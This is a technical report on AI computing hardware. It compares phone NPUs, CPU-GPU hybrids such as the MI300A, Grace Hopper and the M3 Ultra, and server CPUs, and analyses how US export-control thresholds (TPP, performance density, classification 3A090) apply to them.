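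In 2025, Apple put matrix engines in its GPUs for the first time, adding one to each GPU core of the A19 and the M5. It calls them Neural Accelerators. Apple (2025) put the M5's peak GPU speed for AI at more than four times the M4's, and MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro* (2026) reports a similar jump for the A19 Pro. Apple (2026) claims a gain of nearly 30 per cent for the M6 over the M5, and most of that comes from having 12 GPU cores instead of 10.

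Jon Peddie Research notes that Nvidia places its tensor cores in the same way, as small matrix blocks inside each of the GPU's computing units. The Neural Engine remains a separate block on the same chip. 9to5Mac reports that the A20 Pro also has Neural Accelerators in its CPU, and that those in its GPU are twice as fast as before with 8-bit floating-point numbers. A current iPhone therefore has matrix engines in its CPU, GPU and NPU, so an NPU rating covers only part of its AI arithmetic. Defining an accelerator as a GPU with matrix engines would now include the phone.

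### Why memory limits the speed of an answer

For a single user, the speed at which a phone can generate text depends mostly on its memory. A model with 8 billion weights at 4 bits each takes up 4 billion bytes. To produce one token, the chip has to read nearly all of them once. If the memory delivers 80 billion bytes per second, the limit is

80 billion ÷ 4 billion = 20 tokens per second.

The arithmetic is light by comparison. Two operations per weight come to 16 billion per token, or 0.32 trillion per second at the maximum speed. An NPU rated at 80 TOPS would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time, and doubling its rating wouldn't raise that speed.

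Measurements agree well with this. Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, tested Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7.6 billion weights, at 4 bits per weight on three phones with recent Snapdragon chips. The NPUs generated 13.6 to 16.8 tokens per second. The slowest of these phones could copy at most 74 billion bytes per second into the NPU's local memory, enough for about 19 tokens per second.

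One way to loosen the limit is to read fewer weights for each token, as mixture-of-experts models do. Qualcomm says the NPU in its next flagship, the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 6, will run such models with up to 30 billion weights, according to Android Authority's *Qualcomm's next Snapdragon flagship chip wants your AI agents to stay on-device* (2026). But the whole model still has to fit in memory, and 30 billion weights at 4 bits each take up 15 gigabytes. The phones that Cai and colleagues tested have 16 gigabytes, which the model would share with everything else running on the phone.

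The other way is speculative decoding, in which a cheap method guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks all the guesses in one pass through its weights. Bryngelson used it to raise the speed of TinyLlama, a model with about a billion weights, from 35 tokens per second to between 42 and 56 on factual prose and as many as 128 on repetitive text. The guessing did not change the output.

### How fast language models run on NPUs

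NPUs do much better at reading prompts. Cai and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on a OnePlus 15, a phone with the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, and measured prompt-reading speeds of 1,411 tokens per second on the NPU, 172 on the GPU and 59 on the CPU. At two operations per weight for each token, the NPU's speed is about 20 trillion operations per second, or 1 per cent of an H100's dense peak at 8 bits.

The order often reverses when the phone writes its answer. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same phone's CPU generated 55.7 tokens per second. The NPU, running Qualcomm's own software, generated 23, and the phone used more than three times as much energy per token as it did with the CPU. Cai and colleagues give several reasons:

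- The NPU's simplest route to main memory carries about 40 billion bytes per second, compared with 57 to 60 billion for the CPU and GPU. The 74-billion route through local memory is harder to program.
- Generating a token involves about 533 separate operations. Many need only 1 to 3 microseconds of computing, but a round trip between the CPU and the NPU takes 20 to 30.
- The NPU's program has a fixed size, so developers have to reserve room for a long conversation in advance. Preparing for 4,096 tokens instead of 16 slowed one model from 61.6 to 47 tokens per second, even when the conversation was short.

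The best NPU results also come with a loss of quality. The Qwen2.5-7B speeds depend on rounding the inputs of each layer to 16-bit integers, using a scale fixed in advance. This raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by about 20 per cent compared with the CPU version.

Studies disagree on whether the NPU is slower at generation. *Phase Matters* (2026) reports a 1.18-fold speed advantage for the NPU on the Snapdragon 8 Elite with models that take both images and text, though it notes that systems still tend to give this work to the CPU to save energy. Cai and colleagues ran short tests on cool phones, so their results show the hardware at its best.

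Apple's Neural Engine has similar strengths and weaknesses. On an M1-generation chip, Bryngelson found it 3.8 times as fast as the GPU at a typical image-processing layer, with nine times the energy efficiency. When generating 16 streams of text at once, the GPU was 2.7 times as fast. Kumaresan got more than 170 tokens per second from the Neural Engine of an M4 Max, but only with the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, which has 124 million weights.

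### Training on an NPU

Makers design NPUs and their software to run models that are already trained. Training also requires working backwards through the layers to find how each weight should change, and neither Apple's Neural Engine nor Qualcomm's NPU software has an operation for this. Researchers have still trained models on both, because this backward pass is mostly matrix multiplication, which NPUs can do.

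Bryngelson rewrote the backward pass as a series of ordinary forward operations and trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with 91 per cent accuracy. For a network this small, the engine was no faster than the CPU or GPU. Kumaresan trained a language model with 110 million weights for 1,000 steps in 22 minutes on an M4 Max, while the CPU calculated the changes to the weights. Apple's compiler builds the weights into the program, so at first each step required 4.2 seconds of recompiling. Kumaresan cut this to half a second by replacing the weight files and reloading the program.

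The largest models so far are those in *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). LoRA keeps the original weights fixed, but each training step still multiplies by them three times: once in the forward pass, once to recompute results that the phone had no room to keep, and once in the backward pass. Zheng and colleagues ran all three multiplications on the Hexagon NPU and everything else on the CPU. For the backward pass, they wrote code that reads the stored weights in the other direction, so the phone doesn't need a second copy.

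Training a model with 4 billion weights on a phone took about eight hours for 1.48 million tokens, or roughly 50 tokens per second. On a standard test of labelling films, phone-trained models with 2 to 4 billion weights scored within about one percentage point of versions trained on a desktop GPU. In a controlled test, each training step ran four times as fast on the NPU as it did on the CPU with optimised code. The NPU was also 13 to 19 times as fast as the phones' GPUs running existing training software, though that software kept crashing.

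The eight-hour runs needed an external cooler. Without one, a phone reached Android's "severe" temperature level after about 18 minutes. Pausing to cool down reduced the speed to 27 tokens per second.

Three multiplications by 4 billion weights, at two operations per weight, take 24 billion operations per token. At 50 tokens per second, the phone was doing about 1.2 trillion useful operations per second, less than a six-hundredth of what an H100 can reach in practice. The experiment matters more for defining AI accelerators than for the amount of training anyone could do this way. Zheng and colleagues used ordinary phones and changed only the software, so a rule that exempted NPUs because they can't train models would depend on a limit that a programmer can remove after the chip is sold.

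### How an NPU differs from a data-centre accelerator

The gap in programming is narrowing fastest. Nvidia lets developers write their own programs for an H100. On Apple's chips, developers officially use the Neural Engine through a framework called Core ML. They can request the engine, but Core ML may use another processor and doesn't report which one did the work. The direct route that Bryngelson and Kumaresan used is unsupported, and system updates can break it. Kumaresan lists 20 restrictions, some of which cause wrong answers without an error message. But Apple's 2026 developer tools support fine-tuning large models on a Mac and automatically divide the work among the CPU, GPU and Neural Engine.

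Qualcomm's NPU, the Hexagon, is more open. Most software for it relies on Qualcomm's closed routines, but the open-source program llama.cpp has its own code for the chip. The version that Cai and colleagues tested used only the vector units and processed prompts at 115 tokens per second, while Qualcomm's software reached 1,464 on the same phone. By October 2026, Zheng and colleagues had extended llama.cpp's code to train models on the matrix unit.

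Memory is improving more slowly. The M6 supports up to 32 gigabytes, compared with the H100's 80, and reads 170 billion bytes per second, a twentieth of the H100's rate. Large desktop chips such as the M5 Ultra, with up to 512 gigabytes, have already passed the H100 in capacity. Among phones, the A20 Pro has 50 per cent more memory bandwidth than its predecessor, which would raise a limit of 20 tokens per second to 30. Notebookcheck links the increase to a wider memory interface described in leaks. Apple has also moved the memory beside the processor die inside the package. The H100's HBM is in the same position, so the layout alone no longer distinguishes an accelerator from a phone chip.

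Links between phone chips are still much slower than links between data-center GPUs. A phone's NPU has no external connection of its own, so any data for another device has to leave through the phone's ordinary ports or radios. A 10-gigabit USB connection carries 1.25 billion bytes per second, about one seven-hundredth of what NVLink carries between H100s.

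## Packages and modules that join a CPU and a GPU

A CPU-GPU hybrid joins a CPU and a GPU closely enough for them to share memory, either in one package or on one module. In an ordinary AI server, the GPU has its own memory, and whatever the CPU prepares for it has to travel over a PCIe connection. Hybrids come in three forms:

- AMD's MI300A has CPU dies, GPU dies and HBM in a single package.
- Nvidia's Grace Hopper has a CPU package and a GPU package on one module. Each has its own memory, which the other can also use. Grace Blackwell, the next generation, has two GPUs per CPU.
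- Apple's M3 Ultra, AMD's Strix Halo and Nvidia's GB10 are desktop or laptop processors with one pool of ordinary memory for both CPU and GPU.

Phone chips share memory in the same way as the desktop chips, but the desktop chips have room for much larger models.

### The parts of an MI300A

AMD assembles the MI300A from chiplets, small dies that work together as one processor. Four input/output dies form the bottom layer and contain the memory controllers, the external links and 256 megabytes of cache. Three of them carry two GPU dies each, and the fourth carries three CPU dies. The package also holds eight 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM.

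Each GPU die has 40 compute units, of which AMD enables 38, so six dies provide 228. Smith, Loh and colleagues (2024), in *Realizing the AMD Exascale Heterogeneous Processor Vision*, give a rate of 2,048 operations per cycle for each unit with 16-bit numbers. The data sheet from AMD (2025) gives a top clock rate of 2.1 billion cycles per second, so the peak is

228 × 2,048 × 2.1 billion = 981 trillion operations per second.

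The H100's peak is 989 trillion operations per second, so the two chips also have almost the same TPP. At 64 bits, the MI300A's matrix engines are nearly twice as fast as the H100's, at 123 trillion against 67 trillion.

The CPU dies have eight cores each. AMD adapted them from the dies in its EPYC server processors, with changes that allow stacking.

AMD uses the same building blocks for the MI300X, a GPU without a CPU. Two more GPU dies take the place of the three CPU dies, and the HBM stacks are larger:

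| | MI300A | MI300X |
|---|---|---|
| GPU dies | 6 | 8 |
| CPU dies | 3 | None |
| GPU compute units | 228 | 304 |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 981 trillion | 1,307 trillion |
| HBM | 128 gigabytes | 192 gigabytes |
| Peak memory bandwidth, bytes per second | 5.3 trillion | 5.3 trillion |

Making room for the CPU reduces the GPU's arithmetic capacity by a quarter, according to AMD's white paper on the design. The smaller GPU is still as fast as an H100. Like the H100, it is a GPU mostly in name. AMD removed the circuits for drawing pixels and tracing rays of light, according to Smith and fellow AMD engineers.

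AMD developed the hybrid for scientific computing, in research programmes funded by the US Department of Energy. GPUs do the most arithmetic per watt, but scientific programs also contain irregular steps that run better on a CPU. Smith and colleagues say AMD considered a hybrid for Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but couldn't yet manufacture one in volume. One early design stacked HBM on GPU dies, which sat on another die of more than 400 square millimetres. It would have produced more heat than the cooling systems of the time could remove. By the time AMD could build a hybrid, demand for AI had grown, so the company planned one set of chiplets for both scientific computing and AI.

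### How shared memory removes copying

When the CPU and GPU have separate memories, a program that uses both usually goes through five steps:

1. It reserves a block of CPU memory and fills it with data.
2. It reserves a second block in GPU memory.
3. It copies the data from the first block to the second.
4. The GPU does its calculation.
5. The program copies the result back.

On the MI300A, a program can reserve a single block of memory. The CPU fills it, the GPU works on it in place, and the CPU reads the result from the same addresses, so the program doesn't need to copy the data.

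*Dissecting CPU-GPU Unified Physical Memory on AMD MI300A APUs* (Wahlgren, Schieffer and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps by running two versions of each of six scientific programs on an MI300A. One version copied data between separate CPU and GPU blocks of memory, and the other used a single block. The chip's standard copying routine moves at most 58 billion bytes per second, close to what PCIe carries in one direction, so the copying versions reasonably approximate a server with a separate GPU.

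In a program called backprop, removing the copies cut computing time by 35 per cent and total running time by 19 per cent. In dwt2d, computing time fell by 86 per cent, but total running time hardly changed because the program spent most of it reading and writing files. A third program gained almost nothing because it had done little copying. Memory use fell by up to 44 per cent.

Some programs became slower at first. One lost 18 per cent of its speed until Wahlgren and colleagues reorganised how it stored its data. The GPU's memory speed also depended on how a program reserved memory. The GPU read and wrote at 3.5 to 3.6 trillion bytes per second, about two-thirds of the advertised peak, with AMD's own routine, but at only 1.8 to 1.9 trillion with the standard routine that most CPU programs use. The CPU cores never got above 208 billion bytes per second from the same memory.

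Large existing programs can benefit without a complete rewrite. *Porting HPC Applications to AMD Instinct MI300A Using Unified Memory and OpenMP* (2024) describes moving OpenFOAM, a widely used fluid simulation program, to the MI300A with few code changes. On separate GPUs, the program lost time moving data between CPU and GPU memory.

Language models gain less from shared memory because their weights go into the GPU's memory once and stay there, which leaves little copying to remove. Shared memory is mainly useful for simulations in which the CPU and GPU take turns working on the same data. For AI, the MI300A's main strengths are its matrix engines and HBM, and the MI300X has more of both.

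### Grace Hopper: two memories and a fast link

Grace Hopper, which Nvidia also sells as the GH200, has two physically separate memories. The Grace CPU has 72 Arm cores and up to 480 gigabytes of LPDDR5X, a type of memory also found in phones and laptops. The GPU is an H100 with 96 gigabytes of HBM in the common version. A link called NVLink-C2C (for "chip-to-chip") connects the two processors and carries 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, about seven times as much as PCIe.

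Older systems also made two memories look like one, but they did it in software. When the GPU needed data that was still in CPU memory, it stopped with an error called a page fault, and the system moved a whole page of memory across. *Harnessing Integrated CPU-GPU System Memory for HPC* (2024) describes how Grace Hopper avoids this. Both processors share one table that lists where every page is, so the GPU can find the address and fetch the data directly over the link. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) reports that the GPU can fetch as little as 128 bytes at a time, and the CPU 64. If one processor changes a number that the other has in its cache, the hardware keeps the two copies consistent.

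Two memories can share an address space and still differ in speed. Graddon, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Understanding NVIDIA Grace–Blackwell Unified Memory Through Placement-Controlled Microbenchmarks*, ran the same simple calculation on data in each memory. On Grace Hopper, the GPU handled 3,165 billion bytes per second from its own HBM and 345 billion from the CPU's memory. *Performant Automatic BLAS Offloading on Unified Memory Architecture* (2025) reports an even lower speed, about 140 billion bytes per second, when the CPU reads from HBM.

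Graddon and colleagues also tested when copying data to HBM is faster than reading it in place. On a Grace Blackwell system, the CPU updated about a billion bytes of data and the GPU then worked through it. For a single pass, both methods took about 60 milliseconds. For 32 passes, reading in place took 219 milliseconds and copying first took 73. A model uses its weights again for every token, so AI software still has good reason to keep them in HBM, and for most AI work a Grace Hopper is effectively an H100 with a large, slower store of memory attached.

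Grace Hopper's CPU memory is still faster than an ordinary server's. In the KTransformers system, the CPUs had to compute the experts because PCIe was too slow to carry the weights to the GPU. Grace Hopper's GPU can read the CPU's memory faster than that system's Xeon could read its own, so it could fetch the chosen experts' weights and run those experts on its own matrix engines.

Grace Blackwell's GB200 module joins one Grace CPU to two B200 GPUs, each made of two large dies and able to use about 185 gigabytes of HBM. Graddon and colleagues measured 3,963 billion bytes per second from HBM and 304 billion from CPU memory. Compared with Grace Hopper, the first figure is a quarter higher and the second is 12 per cent lower, a drop they couldn't explain. Programs that rely on the system to move their data can run far below these speeds. The GPU reached only 14 billion bytes per second on data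 that the CPU had just created, but more than 4,600 billion when the program requested the move in advance. The link's rated speed alone is therefore a poor basis for classifying a product.

### What counts as one unit

A rule that limits or counts AI accelerators needs a unit, and hybrids offer several. The answer changes the count considerably:

| Unit | Grace Hopper, as in JUPITER | Grace Blackwell GB200 |
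|---|---|---|
| GPU | 1 GPU | 1 GPU, made of two dies |
| Module | 1 CPU and 1 GPU | 1 CPU and 2 GPUs |
| Server | 4 CPUs and 4 GPUs | 2 CPUs and 4 GPUs in the machine Graddon and colleagues used |
| Rack | About 190 of each | 36 CPUs and 72 GPUs in the NVL72 |

A limit of 1,000 units of GB200 hardware would allow 1,000 GPUs if a unit meant one GPU, 2,000 if it meant one module and 72,000 if it meant one rack.

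Shared memory defines a hybrid, but if everything that shares memory counted as one unit, both a phone and a whole rack would qualify. Engineers keep extending shared memory to more processors. *Understanding Data Movement in Tightly Coupled Heterogeneous Systems* (2024) describes a Grace Hopper system in which every module is connected to every other and GPU traffic between modules travels over NVLink. AMD's white paper for the MI455X, a newer GPU, describes 72 GPUs in a single "shared-memory pod".

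The case for counting the whole module as one AI accelerator is stronger, because the buyer gets the CPU and GPU together. Grace Hopper's two processors also share a power budget of 1,000 watts, which the system can shift from one to the other, according to *Automatic BLAS Offloading on Unified Memory Architecture* (2024). But a GB200 module has twice as many GPUs as a Grace Hopper module, and a count of modules would miss that increase.

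The number of devices that software reports is even less dependable, because an operator can change it with a setting. The operator can divide Grace Hopper's GPU into as many as seven smaller ones, and an MI300A into three.

The remaining option is the package, a physical object that a packager can count before it leaves the plant. Counting packages also separates the GPU from the CPU in Nvidia's modules, because each arrives in its own package and an assembler later puts them on the module. An exemption for products that contain a CPU would make no sense at that stage, since the GPU package contains none. Applied at the packager, the exemption would cover the MI300A, which has a CPU inside its package, but not the GPU of a Grace Hopper, although the two have nearly the same peak speed.

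The Frontier supercomputer has the parts of a hybrid in separate packages. Each server has one CPU package and four GPU packages that share an address space. Smith and colleagues describe this as roughly equivalent to four of AMD's planned hybrids. A supercomputer designer can thus choose packages with or without a CPU, and either choice gives programs much the same machine.

If a regulator counts every package that contains data-centre GPU dies, the MI300A and Grace Hopper count the same, whatever else the package contains. However, a B200 with two large dies also counts the same as an H100 with one. A limit on total computing power would avoid that problem, but the regulator would then need a reliable measure of each package's speed.

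### Supercomputers for simulation and AI

The largest known groups of data-centre hybrids are in scientific supercomputers. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has 11,520 servers with four MI300As each, or 46,080 in all, according to the laboratory. JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, has around 24,000 Grace Hoppers, according to insideHPC's *Ceremony Marks Launch of the Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER* (2025). Von St. Vieth's slides, *JUPITER* (2025), describe about 6,000 servers with four modules each, which gives the same total.

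The ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers by TOP500 (2026) makes it possible to check such figures. The list reports a number of "cores" for each machine, and for hybrids this number includes both CPU cores and GPU compute units. A Grace Hopper has 72 of the former and 132 of the latter. JUPITER's 4,801,344 cores, divided by 204, come to exactly 23,536 modules. The same method works for the other hybrid machines in the top ten:

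| Rank | Machine | Hybrid | Number implied by the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | El Capitan, United States | MI300A | 45,000 |
| 5 | JUPITER, Germany | Grace Hopper | 23,536 |
| 6 | HPC7, Italy | MI300A | 13,736 |
| 10 | Alps, Switzerland | Grace Hopper | 10,400 |

El Capitan's number is about 2 per cent below the laboratory's own, perhaps because some servers did not take part in the ranking test. The list describes its hardware as a 24-core EPYC processor plus an MI300A accelerator, but the EPYC cores are inside the MI300A, so anyone adding up CPUs and accelerators from the list would count each package twice. The top ten stayed the same in the November TOP500 (2026) update.

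These machines run simulations and AI on the same chips. El Capitan mainly simulates nuclear weapons so that the United States can maintain its stockpile without test explosions, according to Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025). A fusion project there, *Inertial Confinement Fusion on El Capitan*, combines machine learning with simulations to design experiments for a laser facility. HPC7 belongs to the Italian energy company Eni. According to NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like*, one project on JUPITER maps the human brain at the scale of cells, another simulates the climate at a resolution of one kilometre, and a third develops AI for wireless networks.

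JUPITER reaches 1 exaflop, or a billion billion operations per second, on the ranking's 64-bit test. Its operators advertise more than 40 exaflops for AI. Its 23,536 Grace Hoppers each have a dense 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, or about 23 exaflops in total, so the advertised figure must be based on shorter numbers or sparsity. Even 23 exaflops is enough for serious AI training, and the operators say that one of the machine's purposes is to train the largest models. The same chips run both simulations and AI, so a regulator can't tell by examining them which use they are for.

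The machine at the top of the list, LineShine in Shenzhen, has no GPUs. Its 304-core CPUs reach 2.2 exaflops on the 64-bit test, compared with El Capitan's 1.8. On a second test, which allows less precise numbers and so is closer to AI work, LineShine reaches 7.9 exaflops. TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System* (2025) reports 16.7 for El Capitan. The hybrids' advantage appears mainly at low precision, where their matrix engines are fastest. A ranking based on 64-bit arithmetic is therefore a poor guide to AI capacity, although LineShine clearly has a good deal of it even without GPUs.

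### Desktop and laptop hybrids

The desktop hybrids differ from the MI300A mainly in scale and memory. Apple's M3 Ultra, introduced in 2025, joins two large dies edge to edge. Strix Halo, AMD's chip for laptops and small desktops, has two CPU dies and a third die with the GPU and NPU. Nvidia's GB10 connects a CPU die and a GPU die with a version of the NVLink-C2C link used in Grace Hopper. Nvidia sells it in the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer that cost $3,999 at launch in October 2025. Having several dies in one package, or a fast link between CPU and GPU, therefore no longer distinguishes data-centre products.

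| Product | Largest memory | Advertised bandwidth, billion bytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Strix Halo | 128 gigabytes | 256 |
| GB10 | 128 gigabytes | 273 |
| M3 Ultra | 512 gigabytes | 819 |
| MI300A | 128 gigabytes of HBM | 5,300 |
| Grace Hopper | 96 gigabytes of HBM and up to 480 of ordinary memory | About 4,000 for the HBM and up to 500 for the rest |

Memory bandwidth distinguishes these products well for now, but memory capacity can't. Graddon and colleagues measured 187 billion bytes per second on GB10, about a nineteenth of what Wahlgren and colleagues measured on the MI300A. Strix Halo and GB10 have as much memory as the MI300A, and the M3 Ultra has four times as much, because ordinary memory is cheap enough for makers to put a lot of it in consumer machines.

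Memory bandwidth limits how fast each machine can answer a single user. A model with 70 billion weights at 4 bits each takes up 35 billion bytes, which fits in either product. At the measured bandwidths, GB10 could generate at most about 5 tokens per second and the MI300A about 100. GB10 does benefit from having only one memory. Data that the CPU had just created slowed its GPU by less than a fifth, while the same test slowed Grace Blackwell more than 300-fold.

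Mixture-of-experts models suit the desktop chips much better. At 4 bits each, DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 336 gigabytes, so they fit in one M3 Ultra with 512 gigabytes of memory, while holding them in H100s would take at least five. The model uses about 37 billion weights for each token, or 18.5 gigabytes, so the M3 Ultra's bandwidth allows up to 44 tokens per second. Real speeds will be lower, but still useful for one person.

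The M3 Ultra is much weaker at work that needs a lot of arithmetic, such as training or serving many users at once. Its GPU lacks the matrix engines that GB10's GPU has. Nvidia advertises 1,000 trillion operations per second for GB10, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. Without sparsity, the peak is about 500 trillion. Each GPU in the rack that Verda lists can do 15,000 trillion at the same precision, or 30 times as many.

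This mixture makes the desktop hybrids harder to classify than the data-centre ones. The MI300A and Grace Hopper have HBM, H100-class arithmetic and buyers who run data centres, so almost any sensible test would count them as accelerators. Whether the M3 Ultra counts depends on the test. It can hold models that a single H100 can't, but it has a fraction of the H100's bandwidth, and many of its buyers want it for editing video. A rule that required HBM would exclude all three desktop chips, but it would have to apply to the whole product, because Grace Hopper's CPU uses the same type of memory as GB10. A rule based on the ability to run very large models would include the M3 Ultra, which Apple sells in its shops as part of a desktop computer.

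Apple's M5 Ultra belongs to the generation whose GPU cores have matrix engines. A rule that exempted the M3 Ultra because its GPU had none would not have exempted the M5 Ultra, Apple's next chip of the same class.

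## Lines drawn by performance and intended market

US export rules apply the same test wherever a chip's matrix engines are located. An exporter adds up the arithmetic performance of every block on the chip, then considers whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres. Chips that meet the criteria in classification 3A090 of the US control list need permission to be exported to China and a number of other countries.

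### The thresholds in force

The present thresholds appear in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's journal of regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security changed its chip rules again in November 2026, but a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists no change to these numbers:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
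|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16.

Data-centre chips in the upper tier need a licence. Those in the lower tier can use an exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). The exporter notifies the Bureau before shipping, and the Bureau can still demand a licence. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) complained that the exception amounts to a licence requirement in practice.

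A chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres falls under 3A090 only if its TPP is at least 4,800, whatever its density, and it can then use NAC. As a result, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 3,000 and a density of 6 needs a full licence, while a gaming chip with the same figures needs none. The trade body objected to this difference.

### Why the 2023 rule dropped link speed

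The first version of 3A090, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that carried at least 600 billion bytes per second in total. A maker could avoid the rule by staying below either threshold. Slower links hurt customers less than slower arithmetic, although link speed matters for the largest models. Nvidia reduced the link speed of its A100 and H100, kept their 16-bit arithmetic as fast as before, and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800.

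In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the link condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence, and the A800 and H800 needed licences too. The bureau also wanted to simplify the calculations. One commenter had complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 text.

The density test, added in 2023, blocks another way to avoid the controls, which is to split a large chip into smaller ones. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of only about 3,950, but its density would keep it in the upper tier.

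### The test chips side by side

| Chip | Peak, trillion operations per second | Precision | TPP | Die area, mm² | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 16-bit | 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | Upper tier |
| Grace Hopper (GPU package) | 989 | 16-bit | 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | Upper tier |
| MI300A | 981 | 16-bit | 15,700 | About 2,400 | 6.5 | Upper tier |
| Xeon 6980P at 3.2 GHz | 839 | 8-bit | 6,700 | 1,794 | 3.7 | Upper tier |
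| Xeon 6980P at 2.0 GHz | 524 | 8-bit | 4,200 | 1,794 | 2.3 | Lower tier |
| M3 Ultra | 36 (NPU) and 29 (GPU) | 16-bit and 32-bit | About 1,500 | Not needed | Not needed | Outside |
| A20 Pro phone chip (NPU only) | About 70 | 8-bit | 560 | About 100 | 5.6 | Outside |

Several of these figures are rough. The area of the MI300A is an estimate for its 13 dies together. Apple publishes no GPU speed for the M3 Ultra, but its 80 GPU cores have 128 arithmetic units each. At two operations per cycle and about 1.4 billion cycles per second, they perform about 29 trillion operations per second. Including the chip's CPU would add a few hundred to its TPP. These uncertainties don't affect the result, because both Apple chips are consumer products with a TPP far below 4,800, and the MI300A is far above it.

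TPP separates the data-centre hybrids from the phone and the desktop computer by a factor of ten. Performance density alone separates them much less clearly. The phone chip's density is close to the MI300A's, and would be closer still if its GPU and CPU were counted. Four of the MI300A's dies lower its density because they hold mostly cache and connections and do almost no arithmetic, but their area counts in full. The phone chip stays outside the controls only because it is small and Apple sells it for phones.

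### The Xeon 6980P and the choice of clock rate

The Xeon is the one test chip whose status is unclear. Each of its 128 cores can do 2,048 operations per cycle on 8-bit numbers, so at 2.0 billion cycles per second (2.0 GHz)

128 × 2,048 × 2.0 billion = 524 trillion operations per second

TPP = 524 × 8 = 4,194.

The server maker Supermicro lists three clock rates for the chip in its *CPU Information*: a base of 2.0 GHz, 3.2 GHz with all cores in turbo mode, and a maximum of 3.9 GHz. Intel also gives 2.0 GHz in its benchmark notes. At 3.2 GHz the TPP is 6,711, which puts the chip in the upper tier. It reaches that tier at just under 2.3 GHz.

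The density depends on die area. CPU Wiki's *Xeon 6979P* lists three dies of 598 square millimetres each in a related 120-core chip, a total of 1,794. The package also contains input/output dies, which may count towards that area. They would have to add more than 800 square millimetres to bring the density at 2.0 GHz below 1.6, the minimum for the lower tier at that TPP.

The regulation's wording favours the higher clock. It requires the maximum rate "theoretically possible", which is assumed to be the highest figure the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure. CPU makers, unlike GPU makers, rarely advertise such a figure. The 3.9 GHz maximum is also unsuitable, because a processor reaches its top speed only when few of its cores are busy. The all-core turbo rate is therefore the most natural choice, though a chip may not sustain it while running matrix instructions on every core.

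The phrase "aggregated over all processing units" is also ambiguous, because it may or may not include each core's vector units, which can perform another 256 operations per cycle. If an exporter counts them, the TPP at 2.0 GHz rises to about 4,700, still just below the line.

### Which CPUs the rules already cover

In August 2024, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a study of more than 900 AI chip products to see which ones the rules covered. They calculated the TPP of most CPUs as above, using the all-core turbo rate where the maker gave one and the base rate otherwise. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon processors appeared to be in the lower tier. Tesla's D1 and three versions of Prodigy, a CPU from the start-up Tachyum, might need a full licence. Intel released the 6980P a month after the study, and by the same method it would also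 need a full licence.

CSET thought the Bureau probably hadn't meant to control CPUs. The regulation lists the kinds of chip it includes, such as GPUs, neural processors and co-processors, but not CPUs. The Bureau did name CPUs in a separate, broader control on less powerful chips, which it updated at the same time. So either it meant to leave CPUs out of 3A090 or it didn't expect them to reach the thresholds for some years.

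The wording still covers them on a plain reading. It applies to integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units", and a list of what a category includes need not be complete. A CPU maker could argue otherwise by pointing to another note in the regulation, which mentions chips "excluded" under the note with the list. But the note with the list doesn't explicitly exclude anything, so the reference may be a drafting error.

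Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Should Clarify Whether Chip Controls Apply to AI-Capable CPUs, Researchers Say* reported CSET's request for clarification. The Bureau's main rules since then haven't provided it. The January 2025 text kept a list that omits CPUs, the January 2026 rule changed only how officials review licence applications, and Morrison Foerster doesn't mention CPUs in describing the November 2026 changes.

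Intel and AMD do not have to give a TPP in their export documents for CPUs. Intel's page of export figures, which it reviewed in September 2026, describes two measures for its processors, gigaflops and Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). APP is an older measure of 64-bit arithmetic. AMD (2026) publishes only APP for its EPYC server processors. A customer who wants to know whether a Xeon needs a licence therefore has to calculate its TPP and choose which clock rate to use.

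### Whether to exempt CPUs

The argument for keeping CPUs under export controls is that an exemption would increase the supply of chips for running AI models in China. CSET found that cloud providers were already using CPUs this way. Alibaba Cloud was advertising 5th generation Xeons as an alternative to dedicated AI chips, and Naver, a South Korean provider, was replacing Nvidia GPUs with Xeons for some applications. An exemption could also help with training, because every model that moves to a CPU frees some of China's scarce AI chips.

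Controls on these processors would, however, cost American companies sales. China provided 27 per cent of Intel's revenue in 2023, across all products. Buyers who fear losing access to American processors may switch early to Chinese designers such as Loongson, T-Head and HiSilicon, whose products would improve with the extra income. The Semiconductor Industry Association made the same argument about chip controls in general. It has an interest in the matter, but buyers do have this incentive, and a company that has moved its software to another processor may not switch back.

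A control on CPUs also achieves less than you would expect from their TPP. The 6980P has between a quarter and two-fifths of an H100's TPP, but a processor of its generation reached only about a twentieth of an H100's speed in the tests described earlier.

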